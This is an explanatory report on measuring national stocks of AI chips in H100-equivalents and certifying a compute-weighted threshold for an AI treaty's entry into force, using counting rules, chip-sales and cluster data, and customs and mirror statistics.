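# Measuring and certifying national AI compute for a treaty's entry into force

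## What has to be measured and certified

A treaty binds states only once it enters into force, which may be years after diplomats finish its text. Most treaties enter into force when a set number of states have accepted them. A treaty on artificial intelligence could instead take effect only once the states that have accepted it together hold a stated share of the world's AI computing hardware. The argument for this condition is that limits on AI achieve little while the main owners of the hardware stay outside the treaty, and early joiners may not want to be the only ones bound by them.

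Unlike a simple count of accepting states, the clause requires someone to find out how much hardware each state holds, calculate the accepting states' combined share, and declare with legal effect that it has reached the required level.

### Entry into force and the depositary

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for how states make, apply and end treaties. Negotiators first adopt a text, and governments then sign it. For most large treaties, a signature expresses an intention to join but does not yet bind the state to the treaty's obligations. A state binds itself later, often after a vote in its parliament, by depositing an instrument of ratification, acceptance or approval, or of accession if it never signed. These instruments have the same legal effect, and "ratifying states" below means states that have deposited any of them.

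Article 24 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to specify when it enters into force. Treaties normally do this in their "final clauses", the closing articles that also cover signature, ratification, amendment and withdrawal. If a treaty doesn't specify this and the negotiating states have made no other arrangement, it enters into force only when all of them have agreed to be bound. A treaty negotiated by many states could therefore never enter into force.

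The instruments go to a depositary, a state or official whom the negotiators choose to look after the treaty. For many worldwide treaties this is the Secretary-General of the United Nations. The depositary keeps the original text, checks that each instrument is in proper form, and tells the other states when it receives an instrument and when the conditions for entry into force have been met. The Vienna Convention requires the depositary to act impartially in these duties. Its list of them refers to the *number* of instruments that a treaty requires, which the depositary can check in its own files.

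The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, uses such a count. Five signatories must agree to be bound, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The count requires knowing only which signatories have agreed to be bound. Ratification by either Iceland or the United States would count toward the five, but only Iceland's would also count toward the three, because the United States is not a member.

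A resource-weighted threshold weights each ratification by what the state holds or does. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Paris Agreement on climate change both required a minimum share of a world total as well as a minimum number of ratifications, and several shipping conventions do the same with merchant tonnage. A depositary's files don't contain these shares, so it needs a figure for every state from a source that the states will accept.

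### The threshold as a formula

Write R for the combined stock of the ratifying states and N for the combined stock of all other states. With T as the threshold, the treaty enters into force when

R ÷ (R + N) ≥ T

Stock here means the AI chips that are installed and able to run on a given day, excluding chips on order or in a warehouse. That day, the reference date, must be the same for every state. When a state ratifies, its stock moves from N to R and the denominator doesn't change.

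N is the difficult term to measure because it consists of the hardware of states that have made no commitments under the treaty. These states do not have to give the treaty's staff figures or access. A government might also overstate its stock to keep the treaty from taking effect, or understate it to hide chips obtained in breach of another country's export controls.

Errors in N also have a larger effect than they may seem to. The condition is equivalent to R ≥ N × T ÷ (1 − T). With an illustrative threshold of 60%, the ratifying states must hold 1.5 times as much as everyone else. If they hold 12 million units and the others hold 8 million, they just meet the threshold. If another million units are found in a state that has not ratified, the share falls to 57%, and the ratifying states would need 1.5 million more to reach 60% again.

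The formula is less sensitive to errors that affect all states alike. If every figure is 20% too high, the share does not change. Errors matter more when the method treats one state's hardware differently from another's.

### Accelerators and H100-equivalents

The count covers AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a set of forecasts about AI, explains that most AI computation can run in parallel and that accelerators are far more efficient at parallel work than ordinary processors.

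Counting chips alone would mislead, because a new accelerator can do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses specified peak performance, which can differ from performance in practice.

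*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an illustrative text for a ban on building superintelligence, legally defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. It also gives an alternative definition of 15,840 in "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input (990 × 16). Epoch AI's unit uses 8-bit operations, but Epoch AI points out that the choice hardly matters in most cases, because a chip's peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. Chips that break this pattern would get a different weight under each definition, and a state with many of them would get a different share.

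### How much there is in the world

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated cumulative AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based on company reports, analysts' figures and press coverage. This hardware would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's consumption, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a figure of 17.1 million. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total at around 20 million.

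The May article is the most useful of these for a treaty because it separates chips sold from chips running. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a chip takes one quarter of a year to go from delivery to operation, about 16 million were running at that date. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. The stock on that date could therefore be counted as 12, 16 or 20 million, depending on a delay that Epoch AI can only estimate. If the delay were the same everywhere, it would not affect each country's share of the total. But it probably varies, because power supply and construction times differ between countries.

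Including planned hardware would distort the count much further. Epoch AI's database of large accelerator clusters lists the second phase of a campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, at 20 million H100-equivalents. That one entry equals everything the world's chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, though the database marks it as a very rough estimate based on the site's stated power capacity.

In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cited Epoch for about 20 million "AI chips" in data centres in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. If that means physical chips, it is not the same as 20 million H100-equivalents and cannot be used to update the May total.

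Growth rates give a better idea of the present stock. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview with estimates up to November 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The May figures imply sales of some 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales kept growing at that rate, cumulative sales would have reached nearly 40 million by the end of September 2026. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* similarly puts the growth of computing capacity at 2.6 times over a year, which would turn 20 million H100-equivalents into about 41 million in nine months. Both results are extrapolations from rounded numbers, and nobody should certify a treaty on them. But they show that the reference date matters, because a stock that doubles in nine months will change a good deal before anyone finishes checking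 the figures.

### Who holds it

The United States holds most of the world's AI compute. As of May 2025, it had about three-quarters of the performance in Epoch AI's cluster database, and China had 15%. These shares come from a partial sample, because the database contains only the clusters that researchers could find. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used the data to compare countries and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is generally opaque.

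A newer estimate, based on customs records and domestic production instead of a list of known sites, comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026). It reported that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is still growing, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), which draws on Epoch's estimates.

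Both splits give the same ranking and roughly the same American share. The share for all countries other than the United States and China is about 10% in the first and about 18% in the second. This difference does not establish a trend, because the splits differ in method as well as date.

The accuracy the treaty needs depends on its threshold. On the October figures, states other than the United States hold 28% of compute in total, so they cannot meet a higher threshold without it. If the United States has ratified, a crude estimate is enough for a 50% threshold. A 75% threshold requires a more accurate estimate, because the United States might reach it alone on the cluster data but would need partners with another three percentage points in total on the customs data. Those partners would come from the countries whose stocks are small and poorly documented.

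Both splits assign chips by location, which is only one way to do it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the source of the cluster data, notes that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many systems serve remote customers through the cloud. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are abroad, so assigning chips by owner would give a different split.

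### The final clauses of AI treaty texts

Neither the Council of Europe convention nor the superintelligence draft has a compute-weighted trigger. The convention's entry into force depends on the number of ratifications. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* refers to entry into force several times, for instance to schedule a review conference three years later, but its closing articles, on revision, withdrawal and duration, set no condition for it. Its drafters state that they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration, so the gap may be an oversight. If the gap remained, the Vienna Convention's default would apply and every negotiating state would have to consent. The draft does not weight votes by compute either, since each party has one vote in its general conference.

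The same draft requires each party to locate and inventory every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and to move those clusters into declared facilities, within 120 days after the treaty enters into force. It also creates the agency that would monitor the clusters. Any treaty with a compute threshold for entry into force would have to solve a timing problem, because it needs the compute figures before that point, when no state has a duty under it to report and the agency has no staff.

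The Vienna Convention partly solves this problem. Under Article 24, provisions on matters that necessarily arise before entry into force, including the manner of entry into force and the depositary's functions, apply once negotiators adopt the text. Drafters could include the counting rules among these provisions. It is much less clear whether a duty to hand over national data would also qualify, so a separate interim agreement might be safer.

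The work then follows a fixed order. Negotiators first settle which chips count, on what date, and which state each chip belongs to. An interim secretariat, the staff that collects and processes the data, gathers trade records, official declarations from states, reports from cloud companies and estimates by outside analysts. Reviewers check the declarations against the other evidence, and the secretariat supplies a default estimate for any state that reports nothing. The secretariat then combines the figures into a single share, applying a rule for close cases and protecting figures that states or companies keep secret. Finally, an authorized body certifies that the share has reached the threshold, and the depositary announces the date on which the treaty takes effect.

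## Rules for counting chips and assigning them to states

Negotiators would have to write counting rules detailed enough that two teams working separately reach the same figure for the same data centre. Without such rules, results can differ by a factor of two or more, even between datasets from a single organisation.

### Which chips count

The simplest rule is a list of chip models. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains which chips Epoch AI includes in its sales estimates. The estimates cover the main accelerators of five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and leave out chips for self-driving cars and gaming cards, although some people use gaming cards for AI. Epoch AI also rounds sales of the L40, a lower-grade Nvidia data-centre chip, down to zero because little information about them is available. Such gaps are acceptable in analysts'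 estimates, since the five designers supply the large majority of the world's AI compute, but they are a bigger problem for a treaty because a missing chip might be common in one country and rare elsewhere.

A performance floor would also cover chips that nobody has designed yet. US export controls use one based on total processing performance, a measure on which the H100 scores 15,840. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the H100 exceeds this floor almost tenfold, which puts the floor at roughly 1,600. Some gaming cards are that fast, so a treaty would probably also need to consider a chip's purpose, such as whether the maker sells it for data centres.

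Companies design chips to stay below regulatory floors. After the first American limits of October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips that complied with the limits. A year later, the US government replaced its four-part definition of a controlled chip with two simpler paragraphs, set out in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and banned both chips. Treaty amendments usually take much longer than that, so the list of chips would be better placed in an annex that a technical committee can update until the reference date.

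### Converting chips to one unit

The conversion starts from the H100's own speed, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

Companies rarely announce computing power on the same basis. YTL Power, a Malaysian utility company, announced a supercomputer in Johor with more than 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion operations per second. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed gives about 152,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's cluster database lists only 39,000. Epoch's researchers worked out that YTL was quoting 4-bit operations, which chips generally perform twice as fast as 8-bit ones. The remaining factor of two could be explained by "sparse" speeds, which chipmakers often quote and which count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The H100-equivalent uses "dense" speeds, which leave these out.

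Counting 8-bit instead of 16-bit operations makes little difference to the relative weights of most chips, but other formats can change them. In 32-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's hardware data, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is only 1.2 times as fast as the older H200, while AMD's MI325X is 2.4 times as fast as the H200. In 8-bit arithmetic, the Blackwell Ultra counts as about 2.5 H100s, so a country that had bought mostly Nvidia's newest chips would have a much larger share than under a 32-bit count.

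Agreeing on a number format for comparing chips is not enough if the chips' specifications are incomplete. Epoch AI's cluster database lists Project Rainier, Amazon's data-centre project for the AI company Anthropic, at 400,000 Trainium2 chips, or about 130,000 H100-equivalents. You et al. equate 1.5 Trainium2 chips with one H100, which would put the same chips at about 267,000 H100-equivalents. The database's figure seems to come from dividing the Trainium2's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed.

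Published 16-bit speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, so one chip counts as between 0.28 and 0.40 H100s. You et al. found no published 8-bit speed for the newer 910C and assumed it was about double the 16-bit speed. They can report a range for uncertain values like these, but a legal table needs one number per model, such as 0.35 for the 910B.

The word "chip" needs a definition too. Nvidia's GB200 package contains two GPUs, and companies don't always make clear whether they are counting packages or GPUs. For a planned British data centre with "45,000" GB200 GPUs, Epoch AI estimates 110,000 H100-equivalents but notes that the number might refer to packages, which would double the estimate.

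A fixed table would still treat some unequal chips as equal. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and better memory. The Institute for Progress notes that the H200 runs AI models faster, yet both chips have a weight of about one. Any unit based on peak speed has this weakness, but it does not cause disputes between counters because they all use the same table.

### Installed chips and the reference date

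A treaty might define a chip as "installed" if it sits in a server with power and a network connection and has passed its first test. Spare chips would not count. Failed chips awaiting repair also need a rule, and counting any that ran within the previous 30 days would spare inspectors from arguing over individual faults.

Sales figures don't meet this definition. Epoch AI counts chips once they are delivered and doesn't subtract those that owners have retired, because sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the world total. Old chips may make up more of the total in a country that has had trouble buying new ones. Adjusting for installation time with a standard delay is also risky, because the delay varies. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, an American cloud company, reported about three months between delivery and paid use in May 2025, but only weeks by late 2025.

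Even well-known sites can lack a firm starting date. The AI company xAI expanded its Colossus data centre in Memphis from 100,000 to 200,000 chips. The Epoch AI database dates the larger system to February 2025, when it was confirmed to be running, but mentions evidence that it was already running in early December 2024. With a reference date of 31 December 2024, the site could count as either 100,000 or 200,000 chips. The database also has a separate row for each stage of construction. Adding the two rows gives 300,000 chips because it counts the first 100,000 twice.

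The choice of date also affects what evidence is available. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, ended its 2025 financial year on 2 November. Epoch AI estimates sales up to the end of a calendar quarter by assuming that sales were constant within each reporting period, although they have usually grown. Companies would need to count their chips as of the reference date, so they would have to know the date in advance or keep records that let them reconstruct the stock.

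### Planned clusters in the TRG ranking

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking of countries by AI computing power from the Texas company TRG Datacenters, shows the effect of a loose rule on planned hardware. The United States ranked first with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, followed by the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million and Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million. The ranking gave China 400,000. Combs (2025) reported the result in August 2025 in *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds*.

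The ten countries in the ranking add up to about 79 million H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that chipmakers had delivered roughly 15 million worldwide as of late 2025, months after the ranking came out. The ranking's figure for the United Arab Emirates alone is about one and a half times that worldwide total.

TRG Datacenters took 746 clusters from Epoch AI's database, which marks each one as existing or planned. TRG's totals match the database only if planned clusters are included. The planned Emirati entries are 20 million for the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, 2.5 million and 250,000 for two stages of a project called Stargate UAE, and 55,000 for a site in Ajman. Together they account for 22.8 million of TRG's Emirati total of 23.1 million, and rounding could explain most of the rest. South Korea's total of 5.1 million equals the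 figure for a single planned site. About half of the American total comes from a rumoured Meta campus that the database marks "Unlikely".

The ranking also counts some planned hardware more than once. Stargate UAE is part of the 5-gigawatt campus, and its first stage of 200 megawatts is part of its full gigawatt. TRG Datacenters lists 6.4 gigawatts for the Emirates, roughly the sum of the campus, Stargate UAE, its first stage and the smaller sites. The ranking is also suspect because its text gives the Emirates 188,000 AI chips, each of which would have to equal more than 120 H100s.

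These errors would change whether a treaty enters into force, because plans are public in some countries and secret in others. In the TRG figures, the United States has 50% of the ten ranked countries' total and China has 0.5%. Their shares of the existing clusters in the same database were about 75% and 15% in May 2025. If both ratified, they would meet a 60% threshold based on existing clusters but miss it on the TRG figures. The United Arab Emirates, with 29% of the TRG total, could block any threshold above 71% because of chips that nobody had installed. Federal Reserve staff avoided this problem when they used Epoch AI's data by putting planned clusters in a separate chart. They left China out of that chart because they had too little information about its plans.

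### Military systems and small sites

Military and intelligence agencies also own accelerators, and some of their systems are presumably secret. Civilian departments can own hardware with military uses. For example, the US Department of Energy owns El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does research on American nuclear weapons. El Capitan has 44,544 AMD chips, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents.

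Governments may want to exempt military systems, but this would make the totals harder to calculate. Estimates of world sales include chips regardless of who bought them, so someone would have to subtract a number that governments refuse to disclose. An exemption could also change the ratifying states' share. If they hold 12 million of 20 million units, they have exactly 60%. Exempting 1 million military units, all of them in ratifying states, reduces this to 11 of 19 million, or 58%. A state could also shrink its figure by relabelling civilian hardware as military. Including military systems in a national total that doesn't identify them would be more practical.

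With a minimum site size, counters don't have to search for every server. The superintelligence draft from the previous section requires an inventory of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, the capacity of two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers. One eight-chip server with Blackwell Ultra chips exceeds that limit. The limit is meant to bring small clusters under monitoring, and a treaty that only needs national shares could use a higher one.

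The minimum size for counting a site can't be very high. The 13 large American data centres in the Epoch AI hub held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, only some 15% of the world total. A high minimum would also affect countries unequally. TRG Datacenters counted 230 Chinese clusters with an average of about 1,700 H100-equivalents, so a minimum in the low thousands could exclude many of them from the count. The treaty must also define a site, because if each building counts separately, an operator can stay below the minimum by dividing its hardware between neighbouring buildings.

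### Location, owner and user

Once counters agree on the stock of chips, they still have to assign each chip to a state. This could be the state where the chip is located, where its owner is based, or where the company using it is based. These often differ because many data centres serve customers abroad.

Suppose that an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia with 500,000 H100-equivalents and rents all of it to a Chinese firm. Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally permit Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, subject to some restrictions. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents. Excluding this data centre, the United States has 14 million, China 2 million, Malaysia 300,000 and all other states 3.2 million. These figures are illustrative. The table shows each state's stock in millions, and its share of the world total, under the three rules.

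| Assigned by | United States | Malaysia | China | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 14.0 (70.0%) | 0.8 (4.0%) | 2.0 (10.0%) | 3.2 (16.0%) |
| Owner | 14.5 (72.5%) | 0.3 (1.5%) | 2.0 (10.0%) | 3.2 (16.0%) |
| User | 14.0 (70.0%) | 0.3 (1.5%) | 2.5 (12.5%) | 3.2 (16.0%) |

With a threshold of 72%, the United States could bring the treaty into force alone if chips are assigned to their owner's state, but not if they are assigned by location or user. If Malaysia also ratifies, the two states have 74% by location and by owner, because the data centre counts for Malaysia under the first rule and the United States under the second. By user, they have 71.5%, which is below the threshold, because the data centre counts for China. The choice of rule changes the ratifying states' combined share only when it moves chips between a state that has ratified and one that has not.

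Letting each state choose its own rule would be worse than applying any one of the three rules to every state. Suppose a US company owns a data centre in Malaysia that a Chinese firm uses. If the United States declared the chips its companies own, Malaysia declared those on its territory and China declared those its firms use, all three would count that data centre, and the world total would rise to 21 million. If the United States instead counted by location and Malaysia and China counted by owner, no state would declare it, and the total would fall to 19.5 million.

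The Gulf agreements of May 2025 raise the same issue with real hardware. G42, an Emirati company, is to build the Abu Dhabi campus and operate it with American companies. The TRG ranking assigned the whole campus to the Emirates. Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) argued instead in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* that the agreements strengthen the United States' access to compute.

Use is the hardest of the three to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Rental contracts can also involve several companies. For a cluster in Abilene, Texas, the Epoch AI database describes a plan in which Oracle leases the hardware to Microsoft, which rents it to OpenAI. All three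 are American, but a similar arrangement abroad could involve companies from three countries. A chip's user can also change without the chip moving, as when Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1.

Ownership is more stable, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates it for the largest companies. The treaty would still need rules for joint ventures and subsidiaries with foreign parents. The cluster database lists both G42 and Microsoft as owners of the planned Ajman site but doesn't give their shares.

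Assigning chips by location requires fewer such decisions. A government can inspect buildings on its own territory, and customs records already divide trade by country. Companies can probably supply the figures too. An American export rule of January 2025, which the government has since dropped, would have required some of them to know how many chips they had in each country. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), the rule required cloud companies with a special authorisation to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and a group of close allies, and no more than 7% in any single country of the middle tier, which included most of the world.

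### Regional organisations

Some treaties allow the European Union to join alongside its member states. The EU's stock consists of its members' stocks, so it must not be counted again when the EU deposits its own instrument. Suppose that ratifying states outside the EU hold 10.8 million of the world's 20 million units and that EU members, all of which have ratified, hold another 1 million. The correct share is 59%. If the secretariat also counts the EU as a separate party with 1 million units, the share becomes 12.8 of 21 million, or 61%, and the treaty wrongly passes a 60% threshold.

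The same overlap between the EU and its member states arose in drafting the Paris Agreement. A compute treaty could provide that the EU's ratification adds no chips to the total, and that each member state's chips count when that state ratifies. This would avoid counting the same chips twice and would prevent the EU from bringing in the chips of member states that have not yet ratified.

Shared ownership also complicates assigning chips to states. JUPITER, a supercomputer with 23,536 Nvidia chips in Jülich, Germany, belongs to the local computing centre and EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating European countries. Assigning chips by location would count the whole machine as Germany's, while assigning them by owner would require the treaty to divide EuroHPC's share among the countries that fund it or give it all to Germany.

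## Customs statistics and export-licence records

Customs offices in nearly every country record the goods that enter and leave. An interim secretariat with no inspectors and no national declarations could start from these records, because governments collect them for reasons unrelated to the treaty and publish many of them. But the records cover movements over a month or a year, and the treaty requires a figure for the stock of compute on a single day.

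### From flows to a stock

A country's stock at the end of a period depends on its stock at the start and on what happened in between:

closing stock = opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − retirements

Suppose a country starts the year with 200,000 H100-equivalents. During the year its factories make 20,000, it imports 150,000, exports 40,000 and scraps 10,000. It ends the year with 320,000. If 25,000 of these are still in warehouses, the installed stock is 295,000.

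Errors in the opening stock matter less as the stock grows. If the opening figure is 40,000 too high and the true stock is 160,000, the error is 25%. Once the true stock reaches 280,000, the same 40,000 is an error of only 14%. Since the world's stock has recently doubled in about nine months, a secretariat could start with a rough estimate from several years back and lose little accuracy. Errors in the flows, however, accumulate. If 30,000 exports a year go unrecorded, the country's figure is 30,000 too high after one year and 90,000 after three.

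A secretariat can also use the formula to check the worldwide total. Each export is another country's import, so if the records are complete, the national stocks add up to all chips ever made minus those retired or in transit. The secretariat can compare this sum with chipmakers' sales. If the exporting country fails to record a shipment that the importing country records, the same chips are counted twice and the sum is too high. If neither country records the shipment, the sum is still correct, so the check doesn't reveal that the chips are counted in the wrong country.

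### Customs codes for AI hardware

Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit codes maintained by the World Customs Organization (WCO). Countries can add their own digits, and US codes have ten in total. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a note by economists at the US Federal Reserve, tracks AI hardware using three six-digit codes. The table adds a fourth, the code for bare chips.

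| Code | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Nvidia DGX server |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Nvidia HGX board, which holds several AI chips |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Graphics card |
| 8542.31 | Integrated circuits used as processors | GPU shipped on its own |

The last code misses many accelerators. The United States has a ten-digit subcode for GPUs, but de Soyres and colleagues found that imports under it were far lower than expected from the output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. This is probably because most GPUs cross the border inside graphics cards or servers, which have different codes.

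The same gap appears for chips of all kinds. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about 10%, so it should import around 15%. According to the paper, reported US chip imports are only $40 billion, or 3% of the world total.

The server codes, by contrast, include too much. In March 2026, the US customs agency, CBP (2026), classified an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of 18 trays with four GPUs each, under the ten-digit code 8471.50.0150. Four months later, CBP's *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026) gave the same code to a single circuit board for gaming, graphics and AI. The code also covers a Dell server that can hold up to six GPUs, so a statistician who knows a server's model still can't always tell how many accelerators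 are inside.

Economists can work around such mixtures when they are measuring trade rather than counting chips. *Trade in AI-Related Products*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a tool, built with a large language model, that sorts American ten-digit customs codes by whether their products help to build or run AI infrastructure. Such products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. That category is useful for studying the trade deficit but much too broad for this treaty. Statisticians compiling chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) figures for the Montreal Protocol had similar trouble with customs codes.

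### Value, weight and number of chips

Trade statistics normally give a shipment's value and its weight or number of items, none of which shows how many accelerators it contains. A GB300 rack and a motherboard each count as one item, but the rack has 72 GPUs, or some 180 H100-equivalents at about 2.5 H100s per GPU. Weight is also a poor guide to the number of accelerators, because it includes the rack's cooling, power and networking equipment.

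Value is an unreliable substitute. Expensive servers usually have more computing power, but the price per unit of computing power varies greatly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives two examples. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls, before the US government restricted the chip in April 2025. These imports amounted to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or $82,000 each. In a criminal case over servers from the American company Supermicro, $2.5 billion of hardware, about half of it with newer B200 chips, amounted to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or $18,000 each.

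A billion dollars of imports could therefore represent 12,000 H100-equivalents or 56,000, depending on the chips. Export controls have given China a different mixture of chips from everyone else, so errors in this conversion would distort states' shares of compute instead of affecting all states alike. Applying one world price to all imports would overstate the compute that China bought legally as H20s and understate any that arrived as B200s.

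### New codes for accelerators

The next edition of the WCO's Harmonized System takes effect on 1 January 2028 and has 428 new subheadings. The main changes described in the WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* concern vaccines, dietary supplements and plastic waste. This summary also mentions technological progress in general terms, but it doesn't mention a code for AI chips. The WCO normally revises the system every five years and took six for this edition, so a treaty that needs a new worldwide code could have to wait until the 2030s.

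National codes can change much faster. In January 2026, CBP announced a new American tariff code, 9903.79.01. It covers goods that fall under the three server and parts codes and contain a chip within set technical limits. One set of limits requires a total processing performance above 14,000 and below 17,500 and a given memory bandwidth. The H100 and H200 both score 15,840, while Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is far above the range. The code therefore singles out a narrow class of chips for a tariff, and imports recorded under it don't give a count of accelerators in general.

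Customs officers can apply a definition based on performance, as a treaty's counting rules would. Negotiators could ask each state to add a national customs subcode for goods containing accelerators and require importers to report the model and number of chips. The subcode would not cover chips imported before it was introduced, so the secretariat would still have to estimate the opening stock.

### Re-export hubs and mirror statistics

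Some countries import AI hardware mainly to ship it elsewhere. Mexico assembles high-tech equipment for the American market and gets much of its AI-related hardware from Taiwan, according to de Soyres and colleagues. A GPU shipped this way appears in both Mexican and American imports, so adding the two counts it twice. Hong Kong creates the same problem because United Nations data treat it as separate from mainland China and, as AEI notes, count chips shipped between the two as exports. The stock formula handles such hubs correctly only if they record the hardware they ship out.

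Statisticians check customs data with mirror statistics, which compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. The two figures rarely match exactly. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't. A shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January, so the two countries count it in different years. Importing countries also tend to record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going.

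Trade between Taiwan and the United States gives an idea of the normal difference. The monthly figures in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026) can be added up for the three server and parts codes:

| Period | Code | Taiwan's recorded exports | US recorded imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All three | $54.5 billion | $47.6 billion |
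| January–July 2025 | All three | $61.5 billion | $59.4 billion |
| January–July 2025 | 8471.80 only | $32.7 billion | $8.8 billion |

The Taiwanese and American totals differ by 13% in 2024 and 3% in the first seven months of 2025. For code 8471.80 alone, Taiwan's figure is nearly four times the American one, because the two customs offices put many of the same goods under different codes. A secretariat that compared only this code could mistake a difference in classification for $24 billion of missing hardware.

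The difference is much larger between Chinese and Malaysian records. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Malaysia's figure was 16% of China's, compared with at least 87% for the Taiwanese and American totals. Epoch AI called the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled to China through Malaysia.

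The gap between China's recorded server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded server exports to China is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. If a company makes servers in Malaysia and ships them to China through Singapore, China may record them as Malaysian while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Some of the servers may also have contained chips that China could buy legally, or no accelerators at all. Smuggling is still plausible, partly because, as Epoch AI notes, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. An importer there has less reason to hide them from customs than an exporter in a country that enforces the controls.

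The $3.2 billion gap represents about 130,000 H100-equivalents at $25,000 each, the price in two other cases that Epoch AI lists, or about 180,000 at the $18,000 price in the Supermicro case. Both figures assume that every missing server was an AI server. If so, a stock calculated from Malaysia's own records would be too high by the same amount, and a secretariat using only Chinese records for China would count the chips again there.

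TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese data showing that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. The increase alone doesn't prove that the GPUs were re-exported, because companies were also building data centres in Malaysia.

News reports of these statistics also disagree. Citing Taiwan's trade administration, TrendForce put Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 at $2.4 billion, while Tom's Hardware, citing the same source, reported $1.87 billion. A revision or a different selection of customs codes could explain the difference, so a secretariat should save the original data with the codes and the download date.

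The secretariat could set a tolerance for mirror differences, perhaps 15% or 20% of the larger figure for all server codes together, and ask both governments to explain any difference that exceeded it. Until it had an explanation, it could calculate the ratifying states' share twice, once with the disputed chips counted in each country. The dispute would need a ruling only if the two results fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

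### What an export licence proves

Export licences have details that customs statistics lack, such as the chip model, the quantity and the intended user. But a licence proves only that a government permitted a sale. The buyer may cancel, the seller may ship fewer chips, or the importing government may object. According to Epoch AI, China restricted imports of the H20 after the US government lifted its own restrictions on the chip in July 2025. A count of China's chips based on US licences would therefore have included some that were never shipped.

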